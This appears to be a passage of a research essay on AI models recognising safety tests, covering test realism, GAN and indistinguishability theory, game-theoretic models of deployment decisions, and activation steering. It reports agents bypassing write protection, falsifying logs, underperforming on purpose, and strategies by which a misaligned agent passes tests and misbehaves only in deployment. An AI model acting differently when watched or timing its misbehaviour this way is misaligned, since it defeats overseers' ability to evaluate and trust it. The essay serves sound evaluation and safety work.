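In both cases, the target faced a different situation, so its change in behaviour is poor evidence that it had previously recognised the test and no longer did. The same doubt applies to results from Gram, a similar auditing system for Google's Gemini agents. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, Gram's developers found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero, but the nudges may have caused much of the sabotage.

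To isolate the effect of recognition, a tester has to change only the detail that gives the test away. The experiment by peralice described in the first section did this by adding one line about a benchmark. A tester could do the same with an audit by stopping it just before the target's decision, then comparing what the target does with and without a suspicious detail.

### An order of work

Testers can sensibly start with the environment, because they can check it separately from the scenario. The method in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* is to restage ordinary tasks and see whether a judge can tell them from the originals. If the judge can, the difference can't come from a dangerous scenario, because these tasks don't contain one. The obvious fixes are to use real code, the product's own harness and a container that runs commands. These take engineering work, but testers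 can reuse them in every later audit.

Once ordinary tasks pass, the tester can turn to the scenario. A high-stakes situation needs a believable cause, and may need a complete rewrite, as the shutdown seed did. The tester should also check that a realistic scenario measures the right thing. In Lim and Neo's experiment, agents bypassed the write protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, but they could easily have mistaken it for a fault. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited editing protected files, two of the three models never bypassed the protection, and Kimi K3 did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

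Testers should refine the wording last, because critique refinement costs about twenty times as much as an ordinary audit and can't fix a bad scenario without changing it. They should choose a critic model that takes the test's purpose into account, and record seed adherence alongside the win rate.

The tester should judge the finished audits with a model that was not used to build them, and with real transcripts that were also kept out of construction. In critique refinement, the target model criticises the drafts, chooses between them and then scores the finished audit, so a high score may mean only that the auditor has learned to produce what that model rates highly. The tester should also budget separately for judging. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about $91,000 producing the audits for their critique-refinement experiments and $59,000 measuring their realism. For the harness experiments,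 the measurements cost more than three times as much as the audits.

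## Whether better generative models narrow or widen the gap

Most methods of building realistic tests rely on a language model, the auditor, to write them, so the tests should improve as language models do. A better auditor writes more believable emails and makes fewer mistakes when it simulates a terminal. But the distinguisher that matters most is the model under test, which is also a language model, so the same improvements help it detect the auditor's remaining mistakes.

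### The distinguishing game as a training method

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues turned the guessing game into a way of training a neural network to imitate data such as photographs. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 that should be high for real samples. The discriminator trains on real and generated samples, and the generator then trains using the discriminator's successes as feedback. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) describes training as stopping when the generator wins, meaning that the discriminator does no better than random guessing.

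If the generator's samples are the tests, the two networks in one version of the method compete over

(average output on D) − (average output on T).

The discriminator is trained to raise this number and the generator is trained to lower it. For a discriminator that outputs only 0 or 1, the number is its advantage. The original version uses logarithms of the outputs, and its best possible discriminator outputs D(*x*)/(D(*x*) + T(*x*)) on a sample *x*. In the typo example, where typos are six times as common in real prompts, this output is 6/7 for a prompt with a typo. If T and D are identical, the output is ½ for every prompt.

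Critique refinement has a similar structure, with a critic in the discriminator's place, but neither side learns from one audit to the next, so audits can win too often without being corrected. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the audits, and a copy of the target criticised each move eleven times. With Haiku 4.5 as target and judge, the audits' win rate rose from 66% to 83%. Reversing Haiku's answers therefore gives a distinguisher that is right in 83% of pairs, up from 66%. By the AUROC inequality, the lower bound on the statistical distance rose from 0.18 to 0.42. A GAN's discriminator would have learned to reverse its answers, and the generator would then have had to move back towards parity.

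### How a generator can win without learning real use

A generator can win the game even when T is far from D. Arora and colleagues consider a generator that memorises some training samples and replays them at random. If the discriminator has *p* adjustable parameters, storing roughly *p*/ε² samples (ignoring constants and logarithms) is enough to bring every such discriminator's average output on them within ε of its average on D. None of these discriminators can then distinguish the replayed samples from D much better than by guessing, even though the generator has stored almost nothing of D.

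By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 stored real sessions would be enough to keep every one of the 100,000 questionnaire rules from the section on measurement below an advantage of 0.05, with 95% confidence. Because the rules cover only general features of a session, they cannot recognise a particular one, but a model trained on the stored sessions could do so immediately.

A tester who replays recorded sessions is using a generator of this kind. The distinguishers have trouble telling its output from real use, but an archive of 3,000 sessions has only a 3% chance of containing a type of request that occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions.

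Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, showed that larger discriminators don't solve the problem. They assume that there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. They take a network that turns truly random numbers into the target distribution and feed it pseudorandom numbers instead. No discriminator network of polynomial size can tell the result from the target with more than a negligible advantage. But a seed of *m* bits allows at most 2*ᵐ* different outputs, far too few to cover a varied target, so the two distributions stay far apart in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

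This is a failure for someone who wants to learn D, but mostly good news for a tester. The tested model and its grader together form a feasible distinguisher, so if the advantage is negligible, the misbehaviour rate on generated inputs must be almost the same as on real ones. The missing inputs don't matter on average, because no feasible procedure behaves differently on them as a group than on the generated inputs. This holds even if the distinguisher has a full description of the generator, as long as the random seed stays secret.

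Even a generator that passes with a distinguishing advantage of 0.01 may leave out requests that together make up 1% of real use, along with any misbehaviour that only those requests trigger. GAN training does little to correct this, because detecting the missing requests raises a discriminator's advantage by at most 0.01. A tester who cares about rare harm has to look for missing kinds of input separately, for example by checking whether the generator ever produces anything similar to unusual real sessions.

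Chen and colleagues' construction also starts from a perfect generator for the target, which nobody has for real use. It shows that a generator can fool the discriminators while remaining far from D, but doesn't provide a way to build such a generator for emails or code. It is also hard to prove that a generator fools them. Chen and colleagues show that an unconditional proof, even for quite small discriminators of fixed depth, would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Their experiment used a well-known candidate pseudorandom generator, and a discriminator trained by standard methods couldn't tell its output from uniform bits. A tester whose distinguisher can't separate tests from real use has the same kind of evidence.

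### What it costs to fool every distinguisher in a class

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) prove a more encouraging theorem in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. For any fixed class of distinguishers, and any D that is not too concentrated on a few inputs, there is a fairly simple simulator that no distinguisher in the class can tell from D, however complicated D is.

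One of their proofs builds the simulator by repeated correction:

1. Start with a crude simulator.
2. Look for a distinguisher in the class with an advantage above the tolerance.
3. If there is one, adjust the simulator to make the inputs that this distinguisher calls real more common, and the others less common.
4. Repeat until no distinguisher succeeds.

The process has to end because each correction reduces the simulator's average squared error, which can't fall below zero. In a simplified version of the proof, this error starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least ε² each time, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections, or 400 when ε = 0.05.

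For each successful distinguisher, the builder needs to know only how often it labels real inputs "real", not a full description of D. A company could calculate that rate from its logs and give it to an outside tester without releasing any conversations. Step 2 is harder because the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a successful distinguisher.

In the typo example, the generator puts typos in 5% of its prompts, and the tester learns that the real share is 30%. The tester can correct this by keeping every prompt with a typo and a random 12.3% of the others, but then only one prompt in six survives. Ten independent corrections of this size would leave one prompt in 60 million. Selection also can't supply a kind of prompt that the generator never writes.

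Trevisan and colleagues' theorem starts from uniformly random bits. If no real input is more than 2ᵏ times as probable as it would be under those bits, the simulator's size is at most the size of the distinguishers times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2ᵏ. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so for ordinary text *k* is large and the bound is too large to be useful.

Vadhan and Zheng (2013), in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, give an algorithm that can use a better starting distribution, T, provided that an outside procedure supplies a good distinguisher in each round. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to KL(D‖T)/ε², where D is the distribution of real inputs. KL(D‖T), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(D(*x*)/T(*x*)) over real inputs.

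This gives better generative models a definite role. A language model's loss on real text equals the text's own unpredictability plus this divergence, so a model that predicts a product's traffic better is a better starting point and needs fewer corrections. (Lower loss on web pages may not help much, since web pages are not the product's traffic. Chat training may even hurt, because it teaches a model to write good answers rather than to write like its users.)

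Divergence also adds up over a session. Suppose a generator's output diverges from real use by 0.001 bits per token. Over a 200-token message the total is 0.2 bits, which keeps the statistical distance below 0.27. Over a 100,000-token agent session the total is 100 bits, which is too large to give a useful limit on the distance. If the next generator halves the divergence per token but sessions become ten times as long, the total grows fivefold. Better generators could therefore narrow the gap for chat messages while the gap for agents widens.

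The simulator in these theorems is also larger than the distinguishers it fools, and Trevisan and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. For any limit on the generator's size, there is a somewhat larger distinguisher that outputs 1 about half the time on every sufficiently varied distribution that such a generator can produce. If D contains only inputs on which this distinguisher outputs 1, it outputs 1 on every real input but on only about half of the tests, an advantage of about 0.5, whatever generator the tester builds within the limit. Real traffic surely isn't this contrived. Still, the theorem doesn't justify writing tests with a smaller model than the one being tested, which testers often do to save money.

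*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives a way around the size limit. The counterexamples fix the generator's size and then choose D. If D is chosen first, a simulator of some size can always fool distinguishers much larger than itself. Suppose each round allows distinguishers up to the hundredth power of the current simulator's size. If one succeeds, the builder adds it to the simulator, which becomes much larger but more accurate. Accuracy can improve only a limited number of times, so in some round every allowed distinguisher must fail, including those far larger than the simulator.

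The guarantee covers yes-or-no labels attached to random inputs, not whole conversations, and the simulator may have to be impractically large. Dwork and Tankala's earlier version, *Supersimulators*, gives an example with inputs of *n* bits, a tolerance of 0.1 and distinguishers up to the hundredth power of the simulator's size. There, the simulator's size may have to be as large as *n* to the power 10³⁰⁰. The theorem therefore allows that a modest generator could fool a stronger model on a particular D, but it gives no reason to expect this of today's auditors.

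### Recognising machine-written text from several messages

A tester who simulates users faces the same question as a teacher who suspects that students are submitting AI-written essays. As machine-written text gets closer to human text, even the best possible detector gets worse at telling whether a single piece is human or machine-written. When the statistical distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.1, the detector's AUROC is at most 0.595.

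It can recover by reading more. Suppose a detector has an advantage of *d* on one message and receives *k* independent messages, all from people or all from a machine. It can apply its rule to each one and check whether the number of "human" answers is closer to what people or the machine would produce. By Hoeffding's inequality, the advantage of this procedure is at least 1 − 2e^(−*kd*²/2). In the other direction, Dwork and Tankala note that the statistical distance for *k* messages is at most 1 − (1 − *d*)*ᵏ*, if *d* is now the distance for one. The bounds imply that a detector needs the following number of messages to reach an advantage of 0.9:

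| Distance for one message | Fewest messages that could be enough | Messages that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 60,000 |

The lower figures apply when the machine has a rare but unmistakable giveaway, and the higher ones allow for a slight difference in something common. Halving the distance therefore doubles the number of messages the detector needs in one case and may quadruple it in the other. (The higher figures assume that the detector can feasibly apply the best rule.)

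Simulated text can thus become easier to detect even as the model writing it improves, if the detector reads more of it. One simulated complaint about a late delivery might pass as real, while forty messages from the same simulated customer reveal that the customer never changes the subject or forgets what they asked. Messages within one conversation aren't independent, so the table doesn't apply exactly, but repeated habits give a model the same kind of evidence. Longer context windows and memory between sessions both let a tested model read more before it acts.

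Better writing ability also may not remove the habits. In the experiments described earlier, it didn't help auditors much to have real messages to imitate or several drafts to choose from.

### When machines send the real requests

The comparison with human writing matters less if the real requests don't come from people. A company's software may pass every incoming email to a model for sorting, and one agent may give another a list of files to check. Li and colleagues dropped a question they had inherited from Needham and colleagues because it assumed that a person sends every real request, so it would have mislabelled an automated email classifier as a test.

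Suppose that programs and agents write a share *a* of real requests, and that a model writes all of a tester's inputs. If a distinguisher could recognise human writing perfectly, the rule "a person wrote this, so it's real" would have an advantage of 1 − *a*. If *a* rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the advantage would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 because real requests (D) had become more like the test inputs (T), even though the tester had changed nothing.

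This assumes that machine-written tests match machine-written real requests, which they may not. An agent asks for help because it is stuck on a task, while an auditor writes a request to create a situation, and the two may leave different traces. The writing model's style may also matter. When Li and colleagues had models judge real coding sessions, the judges labelled Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as tests 41% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. Style explained most of this effect, more than the users' tasks did. Judges were only slightly more likely to accept sessions from their own model family as real. Testers should therefore find out which models send the real requests instead of treating all machine-written text as the same.

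If a company's own scheduling agent writes some of these requests, the tester can run that agent instead of imitating it. Only the agent's inputs, such as a customer's email, would still need to match real use. As more software works this way, the tester can produce more of T with the same programs that produce D.

But the shift doesn't help tests match the remaining human requests. At *a* = 0.6, 40% of real inputs still have no counterpart in the tests, and a model that misbehaved only with people would never misbehave in a test. The tester has to include some human inputs or limit the claim to automated use. The company can calculate *a* from its logs if it records which requests came through a program, although a person's chat message may also contain text that a model wrote.

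### Better auditors against better judges

Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of progress. They mostly used Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, but in one set of experiments they used Opus 4.7, a stronger model. The figures below are for ordinary audits without criticism:

| Auditor | Target and judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12% |
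| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3% |

In the first two rows, which use the same judge, the better auditor has a slightly higher win rate, but the difference could easily be chance. The better judge cuts the win rate to a quarter in the last two rows, where the auditor is the same. Someone who upgraded both at once would see the win rate fall from 10% to 3% and might conclude that the new auditor was worse. If they upgraded only the auditor, they would see a small improvement and might conclude that the problem was slowly going away on its own.

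Neither conclusion would be right, because the auditor improved a little and the judge improved much more. (The target also changes with the judge, so its own replies may account for some of the difference.)

Criticism from the target also helps against strong judges, but they remain harder to fool. For Sonnet 4.6, eleven rounds raised the win rate from 12% to 35% and reduced the lower bound on the statistical distance from 0.51 to 0.16. For Opus 4.7, the win rate rose from 3% to 11% and the bound fell from 0.76 to 0.53. A stronger target can write better criticism of the auditor's drafts, but it also judges the result more strictly. The gains levelled off at a different win rate for each model, so more rounds alone would probably not have closed the gap.

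Remarks about being tested follow a much less regular pattern than win rates. In the same experiments, before any criticism, Haiku 4.5 made such remarks in 24% of audits, Sonnet 4.6 in 13% and Opus 4.7 in 19%. Haiku was the most likely to mention a test, although it was the worst at recognising audits. After eleven rounds of criticism, the rates fell to 2%, 2% and under 1%. Opus 4.7 still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs, so a developer who tracked only the remarks would think that the problem had nearly disappeared.

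Training can increase such remarks even when nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of the reinforcement learning that taught it to solve harder problems. On alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Anthropic saw a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues' summary of that model's system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model). The figures for the two models come from different tests, so they don't show which model recognised tests better.

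Later training can push the remarks in either direction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the end of that training stage with the released o3, using a broader measure that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario:

| Test scenario | End of capability training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
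| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the first scenario, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. A fall in voiced suspicion between releases is therefore weak evidence that the tests have become more convincing.

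An experiment by peralice gives more direct behavioural evidence of a change between releases. Cheating fell sharply in Fable 5.2 when a line announced a benchmark, but hardly changed in Fable 5.1. Because the line openly disclosed the test, the result shows how strongly each model reacts to a test, not how well it recognises one. EvalDetectBench gives better evidence that recognition itself has improved, since the newest commercial model in each family had the highest AUROC.

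So far, better models seem to have widened the gap wherever an auditor has to invent the environment and the situation. They are more likely to narrow it where the tester gives the generator new information about real use, as Williams and colleagues did with past tool results and the original sessions. Task length also matters, since a better generator may keep up with a better judge over a single reply but fall behind over hundreds of tool calls. Better writing can't help if the task itself reveals that it is a test.

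A tester can find out whether the gap is narrowing or widening for a particular product by keeping last year's tests and judge, then running both the old and new judges on both sets of tests. Comparing the two sets of tests under one judge measures how much the generator has improved, and comparing the two judges on one set of tests measures how much the judge has improved. The release decision depends on the new judge's result on the new tests, because the new model will take those tests.

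## What indistinguishable inputs would not settle

Even if no distinguisher within the budget exceeds the agreed advantage, the tests may leave out the situations in which a model could do the most damage, because nobody can stage those safely. A model that can't recognise a test may also misbehave too rarely for the tests to catch it.

### A test has to be harmless

Before release, testers don't know whether a model is safe, so they have to limit what it can do. A test of whether an agent would misuse a company's payment system can't let it move real money, but an agent that could never affect anything would be useless in deployment. However good the simulation is, it still differs from real use because the model's actions in it don't have real consequences.

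This is a difference in the world, whereas T and D are distributions of inputs. When a chatbot answers a single question, the consequences come after the answer, so the question can be identical in both settings. For an agent, the results of earlier actions become later inputs, so the simulation has to return whatever the real system would have returned. The tester therefore has to imitate more of the world when the agent can do more.

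The same difference makes success hard to measure. According to *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, testers can't directly measure how well a new model recognises deployment without deploying it, and they can't safely deploy it until they know it isn't waiting to misbehave. They could check whether the model behaves differently in a harmless imitation of deployment than in the tests, but a capable model could correctly classify both as tests. If the model couldn't tell the imitation from the tests, that would be reassuring if real deployment were even harder to tell from the tests, but to show that, testers would need to know how hard real deployment is to recognise.

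One reply is that models have limited abilities, and a difference can exist that no feasible procedure can use, as with the fake access tokens. The difference may also be hard to perceive, especially when the deployed model has little power. For example, if a person reviews every change a coding assistant proposes, real use is already close to a harmless test.

A third reply is that, for models of about human-expert level, testers may be able to bound the difference by having experts try to tell tests from deployment, as proposed earlier. The experts' task differs from the model's, but a misaligned model gains nothing from those differences, whereas it could exploit a difference between tests and deployment.

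The proposal's supporters don't expect it to work for models well beyond expert level, which they think will recognise tests. They want to establish that some weaker models are trustworthy enough to help monitor stronger ones. Even for the weaker models, the argument depends on their pursuing consistent aims. If a model instead takes on different characters in different contexts, it might take on a harmful one for the first time in deployment, even though it hid nothing during the tests.

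### Real situations that no test can reproduce

A reader of the proposal objected that a deployed model may have a billion sessions, and that far fewer tests can't show how easy it will be to tell that the most obvious of those sessions are real. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that events that are very unlikely in tests can help a misaligned model escape detection, so a few real situations that no test could reproduce may matter more than how often the model recognises tests.

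The likelihood ratio D(*x*)/T(*x*) explains why. A test that the model recognises is merely wasted, but a situation that never occurs in tests has an infinite ratio, which puts it in the exceptional set that the multiplicative bound allows for with β. If one real session in ten million were of this kind, no measurement of a distinguisher's average advantage would detect it, but a billion sessions would contain about 100 of them. To show that the share is no higher than that, a tester would have to examine about 30 million real sessions without finding one.

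A company can reduce β by restricting deployment. If it can't convincingly simulate some high-stakes task, it can keep the model from being used for that task, though it then loses the value the model would have provided there.

### A game between tester and agent

To see what indistinguishability achieves against an agent with an incentive to pass, it helps to assume that the tester has succeeded completely. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse this as a game. Their agent can't tell tests from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests, which game theorists call imperfect recall. The game goes as follows:

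1. The tester chooses a number of tests, *N*, and a rule for deciding whether to deploy the agent.
2. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and the tester doesn't know which.
3. In each test, the agent takes a good action or a bad one.
4. If the rule allows it, the tester deploys the agent, which then faces the same choice once more, this time for real.

Without deployment, everyone's payoff is zero. In deployment, a misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. The tester gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. An aligned agent has the tester's payoffs, so it always takes the good action. (The payoffs only describe what the agent's behaviour tends to maximise, and the argument doesn't depend on whether it has desires.)

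Because every occasion looks the same, the misaligned agent can only choose one probability, *p*, of taking the good action. Suppose the tester deploys only agents that pass every test. An agent that always takes the bad action never gets deployed and receives nothing. One that always takes the good action gets deployed and loses 1. For values in between, the expected payoff is

*p*ᴺ × (*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*),

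which is highest when *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). With *R* = 9, this gives:

| Tests | Probability of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 9 | 81% | 15% |
| 99 | 89.1% | About 1 in 92,000 |

More tests make the agent behave better, but *p* never reaches 90%, the point at which deployment would stop being worthwhile for the agent. With enough tests, its remaining bad actions reveal that it is misaligned, and the tester can reject it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen call this effect screening. They call the other effect disciplining, which means that a misaligned agent that gets through testing still takes the good action some of the time in deployment.

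Whether disciplining is enough depends on *G*. If the harm from a bad action is 100 times the benefit from a good one, *G* is 0.01, and an agent that behaves well 90% of the time gives the tester an average payoff of −0.091. The tester then wants only to screen out misaligned agents. If *G* is 1, the same agent gives an average payoff of 0.8, and the tester can do better by deploying misaligned agents too. With many tests and a pass mark just under 90%, a misaligned agent would aim to behave well slightly more often than the mark requires, and would pass. If half of all agents are misaligned, the tester's average payoff approaches 0.9, compared with 0.5 from rejecting every misaligned agent. Tests for severe harm are more like the case where *G* is 0.01.

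### If the tester can't commit

These results assume that the tester sticks to the announced rule. Without that commitment, screening still works, but the extra gain from disciplining disappears. If a known misaligned agent were worth deploying, the tester would deploy it whatever the test results, so the agent would have no incentive to behave well. In equilibrium, the tester gets at most the payoff from deploying only aligned agents, which is 0.5 in the example with *G* = 1.

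Even if an agent remembers everything, a tester can also keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The misaligned agent's best choice is to take the bad action at once, and the tester catches it 99% of the time. But the other 1% of the time, the tester has to deploy the agent without testing it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that if the tester can back out of deploying, such tests are worthless in equilibrium, and the tester might as well decide from prior beliefs about the agent. So a tester who can't make a binding promise needs the agent to be unable to remember for testing to be useful.

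### If the agent has partial information

Screening also works if the agent receives some information about where it is, provided that every signal it might receive has at least some fixed probability, ε, of appearing in each test, whatever happened before. This limits the likelihood ratio of any signal to 1/ε.

If the agent took the good action more than *R*/(*R* + 1) of the time after every signal, it would lose from deployment. So after at least one signal, the agent takes the bad action with probability at least 1/(*R* + 1), and that signal keeps appearing in tests. With *R* = 9 and ε = 0.01, each test has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1 × 0.01) of catching it, so the agent's chance of passing 10,000 tests is at most about 1 in 22,000.

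Signals that occur only in deployment violate this condition. Suppose the agent receives proof of deployment with probability *q* and otherwise learns nothing. Screening then works only if *q* is below 1/(*R* + 1), which is 10% when *R* = 9. If *q* = 0.2 and there are enough tests, the agent's best policy is to behave well whenever it has no proof. It then passes every test and misbehaves in a fifth of real cases, and adding more tests does not change this.

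The 10% threshold assumes that a misaligned agent loses 1 by behaving well in deployment, which discourages it from waiting for a rare opportunity. If the agent loses *k* instead, the threshold is *k*/(*R* + *k*). With *k* = 0.01, that is about 0.1%, and with *k* = 0 any unmistakable signal, however rare, prevents the tester from screening reliably. The warning about a few rare situations therefore still applies when *k* is small.

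An agent that slightly prefers behaving well in deployment to not being deployed will behave well all the time if it is tested enough and can never recognise deployment. But if it can recognise deployment in even one session in a million, it can pass every test and misbehave only in those sessions.

### A clean result from a strategic model

Kovařík and colleagues apply this reasoning to a coding assistant that might deliberately insert security vulnerabilities. The company runs 1,000 tests, expects 10,000 real uses, and initially thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not. If a misaligned assistant would misbehave in a fixed 1% of cases, passing every test would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

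A strategic assistant would choose how often to insert vulnerabilities. If it can't tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from either good behaviour or being rejected, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it would insert about ten vulnerabilities in real use. A clean result therefore reduces the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. Running 10,000 tests would leave the 27% almost unchanged, but would reduce the expected number of vulnerabilities after passing to about one.

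This is consistent with the 3/*n* rule described earlier, which puts the misbehaviour rate after 1,000 clean tests at no more than 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 uses. The strategic assistant's rate is within that limit. Clean tests are evidence that a model rarely misbehaves, but such a model may still be misaligned. If even one vulnerability is unacceptable, the company needs far more tests or another kind of evidence.

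The calculation assumes that the company notices every bad action in a test. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that has the further option of serving its own aims through an action the evaluator mistakes for good behaviour. The assistant would always choose this action over behaving well, and more realistic tests wouldn't reveal that the action was bad.

The agent in these games also understands the tests and the deployment rule, and has stable aims. A real model may have only a rough idea of how many tests it will face. But behaviour can adapt to a test without any planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from reproducing too fast by checking their replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in those episodes. A developer who keeps discarding models that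 fail the tests could likewise select for models that behave well only when tested.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen list three conditions on the task: testers can simulate it, it matters to the agent only in deployment, and testers can judge the result. Testers may be unable to simulate long and valuable projects or judge their results. If a test feeds into training, the task also matters to the agent during testing, because the test can change the agent's later behaviour. They also note that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it expects a successor with similar aims to replace it after a failed test.

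Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluations should allow for strategic behaviour unless there is good evidence that a model is incapable of it, and that game theory can help check safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Some people think that testing will fail for superintelligent AI anyway and that improving it creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive, but they also warn against treating results about a simple game as results about the world.

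### Steering the model instead of changing the test

Testers with access to a model's internals can also change the distinguisher. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs. If the vector makes the model treat a test as real use, the test inputs don't need to change.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a model that they had trained to behave differently in evaluations. They first continued its pretraining on documents saying that the model used Python type hints (optional notes about the kinds of value in a program) in evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always meant a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluations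 than in deployment, but steering made it act as if deployed, even when the cue was present. They had built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector can't simply have encoded the new habit.

Type hints have little to do with safety, but when steering changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the cause is less clear. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a steering vector may overlap with whatever produces refusals. A steered model might then comply more often because the vector weakened its refusals, even if it still recognised the test.

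In their own experiment, they found individual neurons whose activity differed when a model was writing that it might be in a test, and held those neurons at their average level from the rest of its reasoning. In the open-weight model QwQ-32B, holding 30,000 neurons fixed also reduced the refusal rate on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to random neurons reduced it only to 54.5%.

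Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' effect on an activation direction associated with refusal. They concluded that about half of the drop in refusals came through that direction. The loss of explicit remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop, and changes in unspoken awareness explained at most 39% to 47%. These shares may differ for steering vectors or other models, but a tester can't assume that a steered model shows how the original would behave in deployment.

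Other work suggests that a steering vector may have effects beyond those its name implies. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b along features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features related to scheming. There may also be more than one kind of evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind of reasoning, so suppressing both kinds could raise or lower compliance.

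Suppressing evaluation awareness has had mixed effects on safety results. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, it led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the same kind of suppression barely changed Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's score for self-preservation bias, whereas steering the model towards awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unsteered model had rarely mentioned tests, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

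A tester would also struggle to confirm that steering had worked. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled a model's reasoning to remove every detected remark about tests, but its use of type hints still differed by 7 percentage points between tests and deployment. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points.

Reading the activations may not settle the question either. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Ten linear probes and two other families of methods all failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's activations.

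A tester with samples of real use can at least check for side effects of steering by applying it to real inputs that the model already treats as real. The model should have no suspicion of being tested on these inputs, so any change in behaviour comes from something else. If steering reduces refusals of harmful requests by ten percentage points in tests and by eight on comparable real requests, probably only about two points of the drop in tests come from the model no longer recognising them as tests.
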